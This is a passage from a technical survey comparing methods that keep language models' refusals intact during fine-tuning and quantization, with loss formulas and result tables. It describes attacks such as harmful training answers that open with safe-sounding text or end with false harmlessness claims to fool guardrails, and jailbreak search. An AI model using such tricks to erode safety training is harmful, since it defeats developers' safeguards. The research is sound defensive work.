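For versions of the same Llama model, fine-tuned on GSM8K with the same share of harmful data, the constrained loss left a harmful response rate of 20.7% in one study and 61.3% or 78.5% in the other. No single factor explains the gap, because the studies differ in their harmful examples, test prompts, judges and training settings. The length of training may partly explain it. Qi and colleagues' run on 100 harmful answers took at most 50 updates, while Wang and colleagues' runs took 7,500 updates of two examples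 each. The weight on a harmful token becomes small but never reaches zero, so harmful data can change the model more over a long run. Wang and colleagues also don't mention a gradual start, and the original results were much worse without one. Both teams were comparing the loss with a method of their own, and neither had much reason to search for the loss's best settings.

A more basic limitation is that the tightly constrained positions are fixed. Qi and colleagues chose the first five tokens because Llama-2 and Gemma refuse there. An and colleagues observe that this works less reliably when harmful text can appear elsewhere in the training answer. From the sixth token on, β is 0.1, so a token whose probability has risen a hundredfold still trains at 77% of its normal weight. Later methods use the models to compute which tokens to constrain.

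## How later methods choose which tokens to hold

Harmful training answers that begin with a harmless sentence can get around a fixed schedule like that of the constrained loss. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested this by adding a safe-sounding opening to 100 harmful answers and training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on them. The model answered 94.2% of HEx-PHI prompts harmfully after training with the constrained loss, compared with 95.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

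A fixed schedule can also hold back tokens that the new task needs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, left the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss. This made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but its answers to general instructions got worse, because the opening words of a harmless answer also carry information about the task. They also found harmful shifts at later tokens, some of them ordinary words.

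### Scoring the answer as it unfolds

Dynamic safety shaping, the method that *Shape it Up!* proposes, relies on a guardrail model, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Guardrails usually judge whole answers. Here the guardrail reads the request and the answer up to token $t$, and its logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) for the words "safe" and "unsafe" give a score between 0 and 1:

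$$V_t = \sigma(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The training loss moves between imitation and matching according to this score:

$$L = \sum_t \Big[ -V_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1-V_t)\,\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \Big].$$

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy where the text looks safe, but where it looks unsafe, the model learns almost nothing from the training token and stays near the aligned reference. The KL term covers the whole vocabulary, so unlike the constrained loss, it can push a harmful token's probability back down. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the guardrail scores the text so far after every five tokens and gives all five that score.

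The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Granite Guardian, IBM's 2-billion-parameter guardrail. The training data was either the 100 harmful answers or GSM8K with 5% replaced by harmful answers. All figures are percentages, and GPT-4o judged which answers were harmful. Filtering means the guardrail removed every example it flagged as unsafe before training began.

| Method | HEx-PHI, all harmful data | AdvBench, all harmful data | HEx-PHI, 5% harmful | GSM8K accuracy, 5% harmful |
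|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.5 | 9.8 | 24.5 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.2 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 33.0 |
| Constrained loss | 64.2 | 48.5 | 97.0 | 12.4 |
| Filtering | 43.6 | 20.8 | 58.2 | 34.6 |
| Dynamic safety shaping | 27.9 | 10.6 | 14.5 | 36.4 |

Dynamic safety shaping kept the model about as safe as it had been, and training on the mixed data with this method made the model safer. Staying close to the reference cannot explain that improvement. The comparison probably understates how well the constrained loss works. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model with the same loss and twice the share of harmful data, its GSM8K accuracy was 43.7%. Qi and colleagues chose their settings for Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on harmful data alone, that model gave harmful answers 13.3% of the time with the constrained loss and 3.6% with dynamic safety shaping, compared with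 2.7% before fine-tuning.

A coarser version of the idea gives one weight to a whole batch of examples. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use the loss

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s,$$

where $s$ is a risk score from 0 to 1. One of their two critics is a logistic regression on the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The other is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which rates the answers that the reference and the fine-tuned model generate. The activation critic is cheap, but it has no access to the training answer, so a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request could escape it.

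Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmful data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful response rate on HEx-PHI to about 97% for each model. The rate was between 1.7% and 9.1% with the adaptive loss, and between 4.3% and 14.0% with a baseline that used a fixed constraint. For Llama-3.2-3B, both gave 6.7%. A small advantage is expected here, since an adaptive penalty stays near its maximum when most of the data is harmful. Adapting the penalty should matter more on mixed data, where a fixed penalty also slows the learning of harmless examples.

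TOSS, the method of Li and colleagues, leaves risky tokens out of the loss and does not anchor them to a reference. It needs two helper models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers ($\pi_h$) and one on good examples of the new task ($\pi_u$). Each training token gets the score

$$S(y_t) = \log \frac{\pi_h(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token with probability 0.6 in the harmful model and 0.05 in the task model scores 2.48, and one with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, respectively, scores −1.39. Li and colleagues rank all the tokens in the dataset by score and drop a fixed share from the top. The TOSS-Pro variant repeats the ranking and uses high-scoring examples to improve the harmful model. Li and colleagues report better safety and task performance than with methods that discard whole examples.

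The developer must choose what share of tokens to drop, which is difficult without knowing how much of the data is harmful. Dropping a small share leaves most of a heavily poisoned dataset in training, while dropping a large share removes useful tokens from a clean one. Dropped tokens also have no loss to hold their probabilities in place, so training on the remaining tokens can still change what the model would write at those positions.

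### Holding a short list of words

A developer can also pick words from the vocabulary, rather than positions in the training text, and hold their probabilities at every position. PACT, which Wang and colleagues compared with the constrained loss, chooses these words by comparing the aligned model with its base model. The aligned model answers a set of harmful prompts, and both models give a probability to every word in the vocabulary at each position of those answers. A word's score $d(v)$ is how much higher its probability is in the aligned model, averaged over these positions. The 50 words with the highest scores become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and a comma.

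During fine-tuning, PACT keeps ordinary cross-entropy on every training token and adds a penalty with weight 3. Its target at position $t$ is the reference's distribution over the list $S$, weighted by the scores:

$$q_t(v) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u \mid x, y_{<t})\, d(u)}.$$

The penalty is the KL divergence from $q_t$ to the fine-tuned model's distribution over the same list. The target $q_t$ therefore differs from the reference. If the reference gives two safety tokens equal probability but one has five times the score of the other, the target splits their combined probability 83% to 17%. If the list contains only these two tokens, the penalty is 0.24 nats before training starts, and it pushes the model towards the higher-scoring token.

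Wang and colleagues restrict the fine-tuned model's side of the KL to the 50-word list, but do not say whether they rescale its probabilities to sum to one. If they do, the penalty constrains only the proportions among the 50 words, so a model could cut all 50 probabilities to a thousandth of their size without changing the penalty. Without rescaling, the penalty would favour the 50 words at every position, even in the middle of a mathematics answer.

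PACT also changes the reference, because the aligned model tends to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. PACT runs the reference a second time without the user's prompt, on the answer so far, and blends the two sets of logits. The share of the prompt-free version is

$$c_t = \sigma(I_\theta - I_{\text{free}}),$$

where $I$ is the fraction of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability on the list, for the fine-tuned model and for the prompt-free reference. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so $c_t$ always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. In the early part of the answer, where PACT applies it at full strength, this is closer to an even blend than to a switch. Later in the answer the prompt-free share fades.

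Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on AG News with 10% harmful data. The bottom row gives their result for the constrained loss in the same setting. All figures are percentages.

| Training loss | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy plus KL over the whole vocabulary | 36.7 | 73.0 | 89.3 |
| KL over the safety tokens only | 25.9 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
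| Adding the weights $d(v)$ | 18.9 | 51.5 | 89.2 |
| Adding the prompt-free reference | 6.7 | 10.5 | 88.7 |
| Adding the fade (full PACT) | 5.8 | 13.5 | 89.1 |
| Constrained loss | 16.9 | 45.5 | 89.3 |

Choosing and weighting tokens helped, but without the prompt-free reference, PACT was slightly less safe than the constrained loss. Most of the improvement on HarmBench came from changing the target to that reference. It isn't obvious why this helps so much, since the reference has no text to condition on at the first token of an answer. These runs also don't show whether the change would have worked as well with KL over the whole vocabulary.

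In the GSM8K runs with 10% harmful data, the HarmBench rate under full PACT was 29.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B, 4.0% for Llama-3.2-1B and 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Under the constrained loss, the rates had ranged from 34.5% to 80.0%. Accuracy was at most 2.2 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell below the aligned model's own 9.5%, which is consistent with a target that favours refusal words. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the model also refused harmless requests more often. Training took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times the memory.

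A simpler method needs no base model. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, take words straight from common refusals: "I", "cannot" and "can't". Their safety token regularization penalizes any change in the logits of these words:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} \big(\ell^{\,\mathrm{ref}}_{t,k} - \ell^{\,\theta}_{t,k}\big)^2,$$

where $\ell_{t,k}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after LoRA fine-tuning, with one held word. For Alpaca, the two figures in a cell are for LoRA ranks 16 and 32 (a higher rank means more trainable weights).

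| Model and data | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Holding "I" | Holding "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0 | 23.7; 31.7 | 2.9; 0 | 3.4; 0.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, Alpaca | 1.4 | 13.8; 14.5 | 3.1; 1.5 | 3.5; 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful answers | 0 | 62.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B, 100 harmful answers | 12.7 | 47.3 | 13.5 | 7.7 |

The penalty only slightly worsened performance on the new data. In one comparison, it raised the loss on held-out examples from 0.79 to between 0.80 and 0.81. However, Bach and Tran used a larger $\lambda$ for data they considered risky and a smaller one for harmless data. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data may not know which kind it has.

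### One answer under three methods

*Shape it Up!* illustrates its score with a training example in which the user requests a script to break into a database. The answer begins with a refusal, then provides the script, and ends with another refusal. A shortened version could read: "I cannot assist with that. Sure, here is a script that opens the database. Sorry, I cannot assist with that."

If the guardrail scores the three sentences 0.95, 0.05 and 0.90, and $\lambda = 0.5$, dynamic safety shaping trains on the first refusal at 95% of the normal weight. In the second sentence, the cross-entropy weight drops to 5% and the KL term gets a weight of 0.475. At "Sure", the KL term pulls the model towards what the reference would do after a refusal, which is probably to stop or offer other help. A few words later, the reference might well continue the script, so the KL term keeps the model from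 learning more harm there but does not teach it to refuse. The last sentence trains at 90% of the normal weight and teaches the model to return to refusing after a harmful stretch, much like the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues wrote deliberately.

PACT trains on all three sentences at full weight, including "Sure, here is a script". An added penalty protects the model by holding the probabilities of words such as "I" and "cannot" at each position. Whether the model learns the harmful sentence depends on whether the training loss or the penalty is stronger. Under the constrained loss, the tightly held tokens would all fall within the first refusal, and "Sure" would train almost freely.

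TOSS needs probabilities from its helper models, the harmful model and the task model. Suppose they give "Sure" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05 respectively, "script" 0.3 and 0.2, and the first "cannot" 0.01 and 0.05. The scores are then 2.48, 0.41 and −1.61. With a cutoff of 1, TOSS drops "Sure" and trains on the other two words.

| Part of the answer | Dynamic safety shaping | PACT | TOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
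| First refusal | Trains on the text | Trains on the text, holds 50 words | Trains on the text |
| Harmful sentence | Holds the whole distribution | Trains on the text, holds 50 words | Drops the highest-scoring tokens, trains on the rest |
| Second refusal | Trains on the text | Trains on the text, holds 50 words | Trains on the text |

### Whether the held words need to be special

PACT and safety token regularization both assume that a model's safety depends on a few tokens. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the logits of the 50 safety tokens while Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers, with no training. Raising them by 5 cut the harmful response rate on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising random tokens left it at 35.0%. This shows that pushing a model towards "I cannot" makes it refuse. Wang and colleagues don't report how the same change affected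 answers to harmless requests. Banning the 50 tokens raised the harmful response rate from 33.5% to only 41.5%, which suggests that the model can avoid harmful answers without them.

Bach and Tran repeated the Alpaca training of Llama-2 but held randomly chosen words instead of refusal words, and this also made the model safer. They suggest that preserving any token-level information from the original model may help preserve its safety, but they are uncertain about the mechanism.

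The two results are compatible because raising a token's logit during generation differs from holding it constant during training. If fine-tuning leaves the output matrix unchanged, as LoRA usually does, a logit is the dot product of the model's final hidden state and a fixed vector for that token. All tokens share that hidden state, so training has to limit how far it moves to keep any one token's logit constant. This can protect refusals even if the token is unrelated to them.

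Holding a word's logit fixed does not fix its probability, which also depends on the logits of all the other words. Suppose that "I" has a logit of 10 and "Sure" a logit of 3, and that no other word matters. "I" then has a probability of 99.9%. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sure" to 12, the probability of "I" falls to 12%, even though its own logit has not changed and the penalty is still zero. This also suggests that when the method works, it probably protects the model by slowing change in general rather than by holding a particular word.

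Another of Bach and Tran's results fits this reading. When they trained on commonsense reasoning questions with a LoRA rank of 64, average accuracy was 54.8% with ordinary LoRA and 70.8% with the penalty. At rank 16, the two methods scored about the same. It is not obvious why a penalty on refusal words would improve commonsense reasoning, but a general limit on change can stabilize training that would otherwise go wrong.

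The random-word test used harmless data, and in Qi and colleagues' runs a gradual start alone was nearly enough against such data. Random words may likewise be enough only in this easier case. Showing whether the choice of words matters when the data directly trains the model not to refuse would require a run on the 100 harmful answers, or a version of PACT with 50 random words. Until then, the evidence better supports the claim that holding some outputs helps than the claim that refusal words are the right ones to hold, which rests mainly on the improvement from 73.0% to 51.5% in PACT's HarmBench results.

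### Matching every token on separate safety prompts

If the choice of words matters less than it seemed, the choice of text may matter more. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, match the full next-token distribution, but on a small set of safety examples that the developer supplies. The new task keeps its ordinary loss. Each training step computes two gradients, $g_u$ for the user's data and $g_a$ for the forward KL from the aligned reference on the safety examples. If their dot product is negative, following the user's gradient would make the model less safe. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

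$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_a}{\|g_a\|^2}\, g_a,$$

and updates the model with $g_u' + \rho g_a$, where $\rho$ is normally 1. Take $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_u = (-2, 3)$. Adding them gives $(-1, 3)$, which still works against safety. Projection first turns $g_u$ into $(0, 3)$, and the combined update is $(1, 3)$. The guarantee holds only for small steps and only for the safety examples in the current batch.

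Developers could instead train on written refusals for the same prompts. Yi and colleagues argue that a written refusal is a sparse signal, since it specifies only one correct token at each position. The reference's distribution also gives a target probability for every alternative. At the start of training, the fine-tuned model still equals the reference, so the KL and its gradient are zero, and the term acts only after the model has drifted. Cross-entropy on a few written refusals, by contrast, pushes the model towards those particular texts from the first step.

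In their ablation, KL worked better than refusal training when safety examples were scarce. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on SST-2 with 10% harmful data. With ten safety examples, the harmful response rate was 4.6% with KL and 31.5% with refusal training. Refusal training needed at least 100 examples to reach a similar level, while KL did about equally well with 20 to 200 examples. The next table separates the parts of the method for the same model and task, with 20% harmful data and 100 safety examples.

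| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Computing cost (GB-hours of GPU memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1 | 94.4 | 7.3 |
| Mixing refusals into the data | 32.7 | 93.8 | – |
| Projection with refusal training | 11.7 | 93.7 | 14.4 |
| Projection with KL | 4.4 | 93.5 | 27.7 |

None of these runs uses KL without projection, so they don't show how much projection adds to KL. The gradient conflicts that projection removes were small. The cosine between the two gradients was −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with only harmful data. With only harmless data it was 0.02, so there was no conflict to remove.

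The safety examples, harmful training data and test prompts in this study all come from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails, which makes the test easier. In a more independent check, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on AG News with 10% harmful data. The model's HarmBench rate was 9.5% before fine-tuning, 9.0% after fine-tuning with SafeGrad and 1.0% with PACT, so SafeGrad left it almost unchanged. StrongREJECT rates were 1.3% for SafeGrad and 2.6% for PACT, and task accuracy was 87.2% and 87.8%, respectively.

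### When the guardrail or critic is wrong

When a filter misses a harmful example, the whole example stays in the training data. Llama Guard 3 8B labeled 18% of the 100 harmful answers safe, and Granite Guardian 2B labeled 3% safe. Llama-3.2-1B's harmful response rate on AdvBench was 43.6% when Llama Guard filtered the training data and 20.8% when Granite Guardian did. The table shows the results, in percent, of dynamic safety shaping with four guardrails on the same data.

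| Guardrail | Harmful answers passed as safe | HEx-PHI harmful rate | AdvBench harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 3 | 27.9 | 10.6 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 3 | 27.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 15 | 30.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18 | 24.5 | 9.8 |

*Shape it Up!* concludes that guardrails with lower miss rates produce safer models, but in these results the guardrail with the most misses produced the safest model. The miss rate on whole answers may be the wrong measure for this method, because a guardrail can pass a complete answer and still give low scores to many of its prefixes. Also, a filter treats a score of 0.6 as safe, but that score still gives the KL term 40% of its strength.

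The same property helps dynamic safety shaping against deliberate deception, because the guardrail has already scored the rest of the answer by the time a false claim appears at the end. When every harmful answer ended with a claim that it contained nothing harmful, Granite Guardian 2B passed 34% of them instead of 3%. Filtering then left an AdvBench rate of 85.2%, close to the 98.7% of ordinary fine-tuning, while dynamic safety shaping left 15.4%.

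The method has less defence against harm that the guardrail does not recognize. If the guardrail's policy leaves out some kind of harm, $V_t$ stays near 1 throughout answers containing it, and the loss becomes ordinary fine-tuning. The main theorem in *Shape it Up!* does not show how much this matters. It adds the guardrail's worst miss rate on any harmful passage to a KL bound on the harmful rate, but that bound already holds without the addition. The effect of a miss enters through the KL, which can grow when the model trains on harmful text that the guardrail passed.

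Goel and colleagues bound the effect of an imperfect critic by a constant times the average difference between its risk score and the true risk. This average can be small even when the critic makes serious errors. For example, a critic that rates 100 harmful examples in a dataset of 10,000 as completely safe, and is right about the rest, has an average error of only 0.01. In their loss, a $\beta_{\min}$ above zero still keeps some KL penalty on examples that the critic considers safe, a safeguard that dynamic safety shaping lacks.

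A guardrail that wrongly flags harmless medical or computer security text would slow learning, because it would hold the model near the reference on the material the developer wants it to learn.

Even a perfect guardrail would miss harmless data that weakens refusals. On GSM8K, the guardrail's average score correctly stays near 1 from the first token to the last, so dynamic safety shaping is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. It therefore offers little protection against the kind of damage that Alpaca caused in Llama-2. Safety token regularization and PACT apply their penalties to every training example, without needing to find harm in the text.

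## The case for rewarding the aligned model's answers over unsafe ones

The methods described so far compare the fine-tuned model with the aligned reference one token at a time. A preference objective instead trains the model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. To protect refusals, the objective can use the aligned reference's reply to a harmful request as the chosen answer and a reply that complies with the request as the rejected one.

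The main argument for training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers is that they show the model what to avoid as well as what to copy. Cross-entropy on a refusal lowers the probability of a harmful answer only because probabilities must sum to one, whereas a preference objective directly lowers the probability of a particular harmful answer, starting where it differs from the chosen one. If the chosen answer is "I cannot assist with that" and the rejected answer opens with the same sentence but then supplies the requested harmful script, the updates cancel over the shared sentence. Training then takes effect from the token where the chosen answer ends and the rejected one starts to comply. A fixed schedule of constrained token positions would miss that token.

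Preference pairs also let the fine-tuned model change its wording. A preference loss depends only on the total probability of each of the two answers, whereas matching over the whole vocabulary penalizes every change in the next-token probabilities, including a harmless change of tone. The chosen answers are plain text, so any aligned model can write them, even one with a different vocabulary. Token-level matching needs probabilities from both models over the same tokens.

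### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO began as a simpler form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure, people compare pairs of answers, a developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the reward while a KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the developer can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

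Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The older procedure looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A large $\beta$ makes movement away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ expensive. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

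The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it to get

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$. It has the same form as the solution behind the constrained loss, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

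Suppose $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The best model then refuses 29% of the time at β = 2, 65% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward is thus a scaled log ratio plus a term that nobody can compute, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. Pairs remove the problem. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, makes the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ equal to $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Both answers share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

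$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The margin $m$ measures how much more the model has raised the chosen answer than the rejected one. The gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

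Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ that shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.12 at 20 nats and 0.007 at 50. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate when they left this weight out. The constrained loss has a similar weight but no gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability.

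### Three jobs for a reference model

In preference training, "reference" can mean the model that supplies the starting weights, the model that supplies the zero point in the log ratios, or the model that writes the chosen answers. In DPO's standard recipe, one model fills all three roles. A developer fine-tunes it on good example answers, it writes both answers in each pair for people to rank, and a frozen copy then serves as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

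A developer can also use one model to write the answers and another as the reference, as Rafailov and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Their summarization pairs came from a different, similarly trained model. In their dialogue data, an unidentified language model had written the answers, so they first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen answers so that the reference model would not assign them low probability.

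An aligned model can write the chosen answers without also serving as the reference model. In that case the loss uses only the text it wrote, not its probabilities. The reference model supplies only the baseline log probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers.

The choice of zero point matters because DPO rewards changes in probability relative to it. Suppose the aligned reference assigns a probability of 0.9 to a short refusal and 0.01 to a harmful answer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes these to 0.01 and 0.5, and a developer then tries to repair the model with DPO. The table gives the margin in nats under two choices of zero point.

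| State of the model | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin, damaged model as zero point | Margin, aligned reference as zero point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | −8.4 |
| Partly repaired | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.2 | −5.2 |
| Same as the aligned reference | 0.9 | 0.01 | 8.4 | 0 |

The partly repaired model is still twice as likely to give the harmful answer as the refusal. Its margin is already positive when measured against the damaged model, and its updates have started to shrink. When measured against the aligned reference, the margin is negative and the updates are still larger than they would be at a margin of zero.

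The bottom row shows how DPO differs from token-level matching. A KL penalty has no effect on a model that equals the aligned reference. With that reference as the zero point, the DPO loss there is still 0.69 and the weight is 0.5, so training moves the model past the reference. This can make the model safer than the original, which a penalty for leaving the original is not designed to do, but it can also make the model refuse too much.

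### Letting the safe model write the chosen answers

In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) used pairs of this kind to train a baseline for comparison with their method. They collected two answers to each of 1,600 harmful prompts, one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one from an uncensored community version fine-tuned to comply with nearly every request. The safety-trained model's answer was always the chosen one. They then used DPO to train the uncensored version, which presumably also served as the reference model.

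The table gives percentages. Llama Guard 3 classified answers as harmful or not, and GPT-4o mini identified refusals on two sets of 100 harmless requests each. AutoDAN searches for prompts that get around refusals.

| Model | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, AutoDAN | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored Llama | 91.2 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 5.0 |
| After 100 updates of 16 pairs | 82.2 | 48.9 | 93.0 | 4.8 |
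| After 800 updates of 4 pairs | 56.2 | 25.8 | 80.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | – | – | 14.9 |

Training on the pairs made the model safer, but still far from safe. The longer run cut harmful answers to StrongREJECT by two thirds and barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but the model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the AdvBench prompts. It did slightly better on school mathematics than the uncensored model. Dineen and colleagues note that smaller batches may make DPO safer, but with substantially less helpful answers to innocuous prompts.

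*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to repair models after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on smaller hardware. Quantization can weaken refusals much as fine-tuning does. Three of the quantization methods they tested adjust the weights using a small calibration dataset. When that dataset was ten harmless conversations, the resulting 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to between 16.9% and 42.3% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.3% for the original.

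Q-resafe sends each prompt to the original model and the quantized one, then uses the original's answer as the chosen response and the quantized model's answer as the rejected one. DPO starts from the quantized model and also uses it as the reference model. To protect general ability, training updates only the weights that score highest on a gradient-based measure of importance, the top 60% in the main runs. After one pass over UltraChat, a public collection of harmless conversations, the 4-bit Llama's harmful response rate was 1.8%. With 2-bit weights, the rate was 12.4%, compared with 36.9% to 82.0% for the other quantization methods.

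| Share of weights updated | Harmful answers (%) | MT-Bench score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 |

The prompts in these runs were harmless, so most of the rejected answers were safe. Each was rejected only because the quantized model wrote it. Chen and colleagues compare this to distillation. The comparison fits, because the pairs seem to have restored refusals by pulling the model as a whole back towards the original. But the repaired model wasn't a faithful copy, since it scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the unquantized original scored 6.65.

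A short calculation shows what such pairs teach in principle. Suppose one model, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, writes every chosen answer and another, $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$, writes every rejected one. Given two answers, the best possible guess about which model wrote which depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each answer. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough model, DPO's scaled log ratio has to reproduce that guess, which gives

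$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the unsafe model is also the reference model, as in Q-resafe, the ideal solution at β = 1 is the safe model, which is also the ideal solution for distillation. A smaller β overshoots the safe model. Suppose the safe model refuses a certain harmless request 10% of the time and the unsafe model 5%. The ideal solution refuses it 10% of the time at β = 1 but 98.9% at β = 0.1, because the ratio between the two models' probabilities is raised to the tenth power. Training on a limited number of pairs stops well before this point, as the low refusal rates in the uncensored Llama experiment suggest. The tendency to overshoot still matters because developers often use a β near 0.1.

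Quantization is an easier case than fine-tuning, because the developer wants the original's behaviour back on every prompt. After fine-tuning, preferring the original's answers on the new task's prompts would undo the new skill, so the developer would have to restrict the pairs to prompts where the original's behaviour should survive, such as harmful requests. Neither the quantization repair nor the uncensored Llama experiment required the model to learn a new task at the same time. Both are therefore evidence that pairs can repair a model, but only indirect evidence that they can prevent the damage.

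### Gains from general safety pairs

Other studies have used preference training to make models safer than they were originally. In an early example, *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained Falcon 11B, a 2024 model, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answer pairs that marks which answer is safer. The share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe rose from 57.64% to 99.90% on a large set of harmful requests and its adversarial version. On adversarial tests of toxic language, average toxicity fell from over 0.6 to below 0.07.

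General ability also fell, particularly in mathematics. Alami and colleagues compared DPO with several other preference losses and found that noise contrastive alignment best balanced safety and general ability. Its loss includes terms that grow when either answer becomes more probable than it is under the reference model, which limits how much training can raise the chosen answer's probability. The safety score alone can't show whether the model has become too cautious.

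In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) asked how little data is enough to make a model more resistant to jailbreaking. They used four instruction models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. This is one of the few studies here that include large models. The developers of all four models had already used DPO in safety training.

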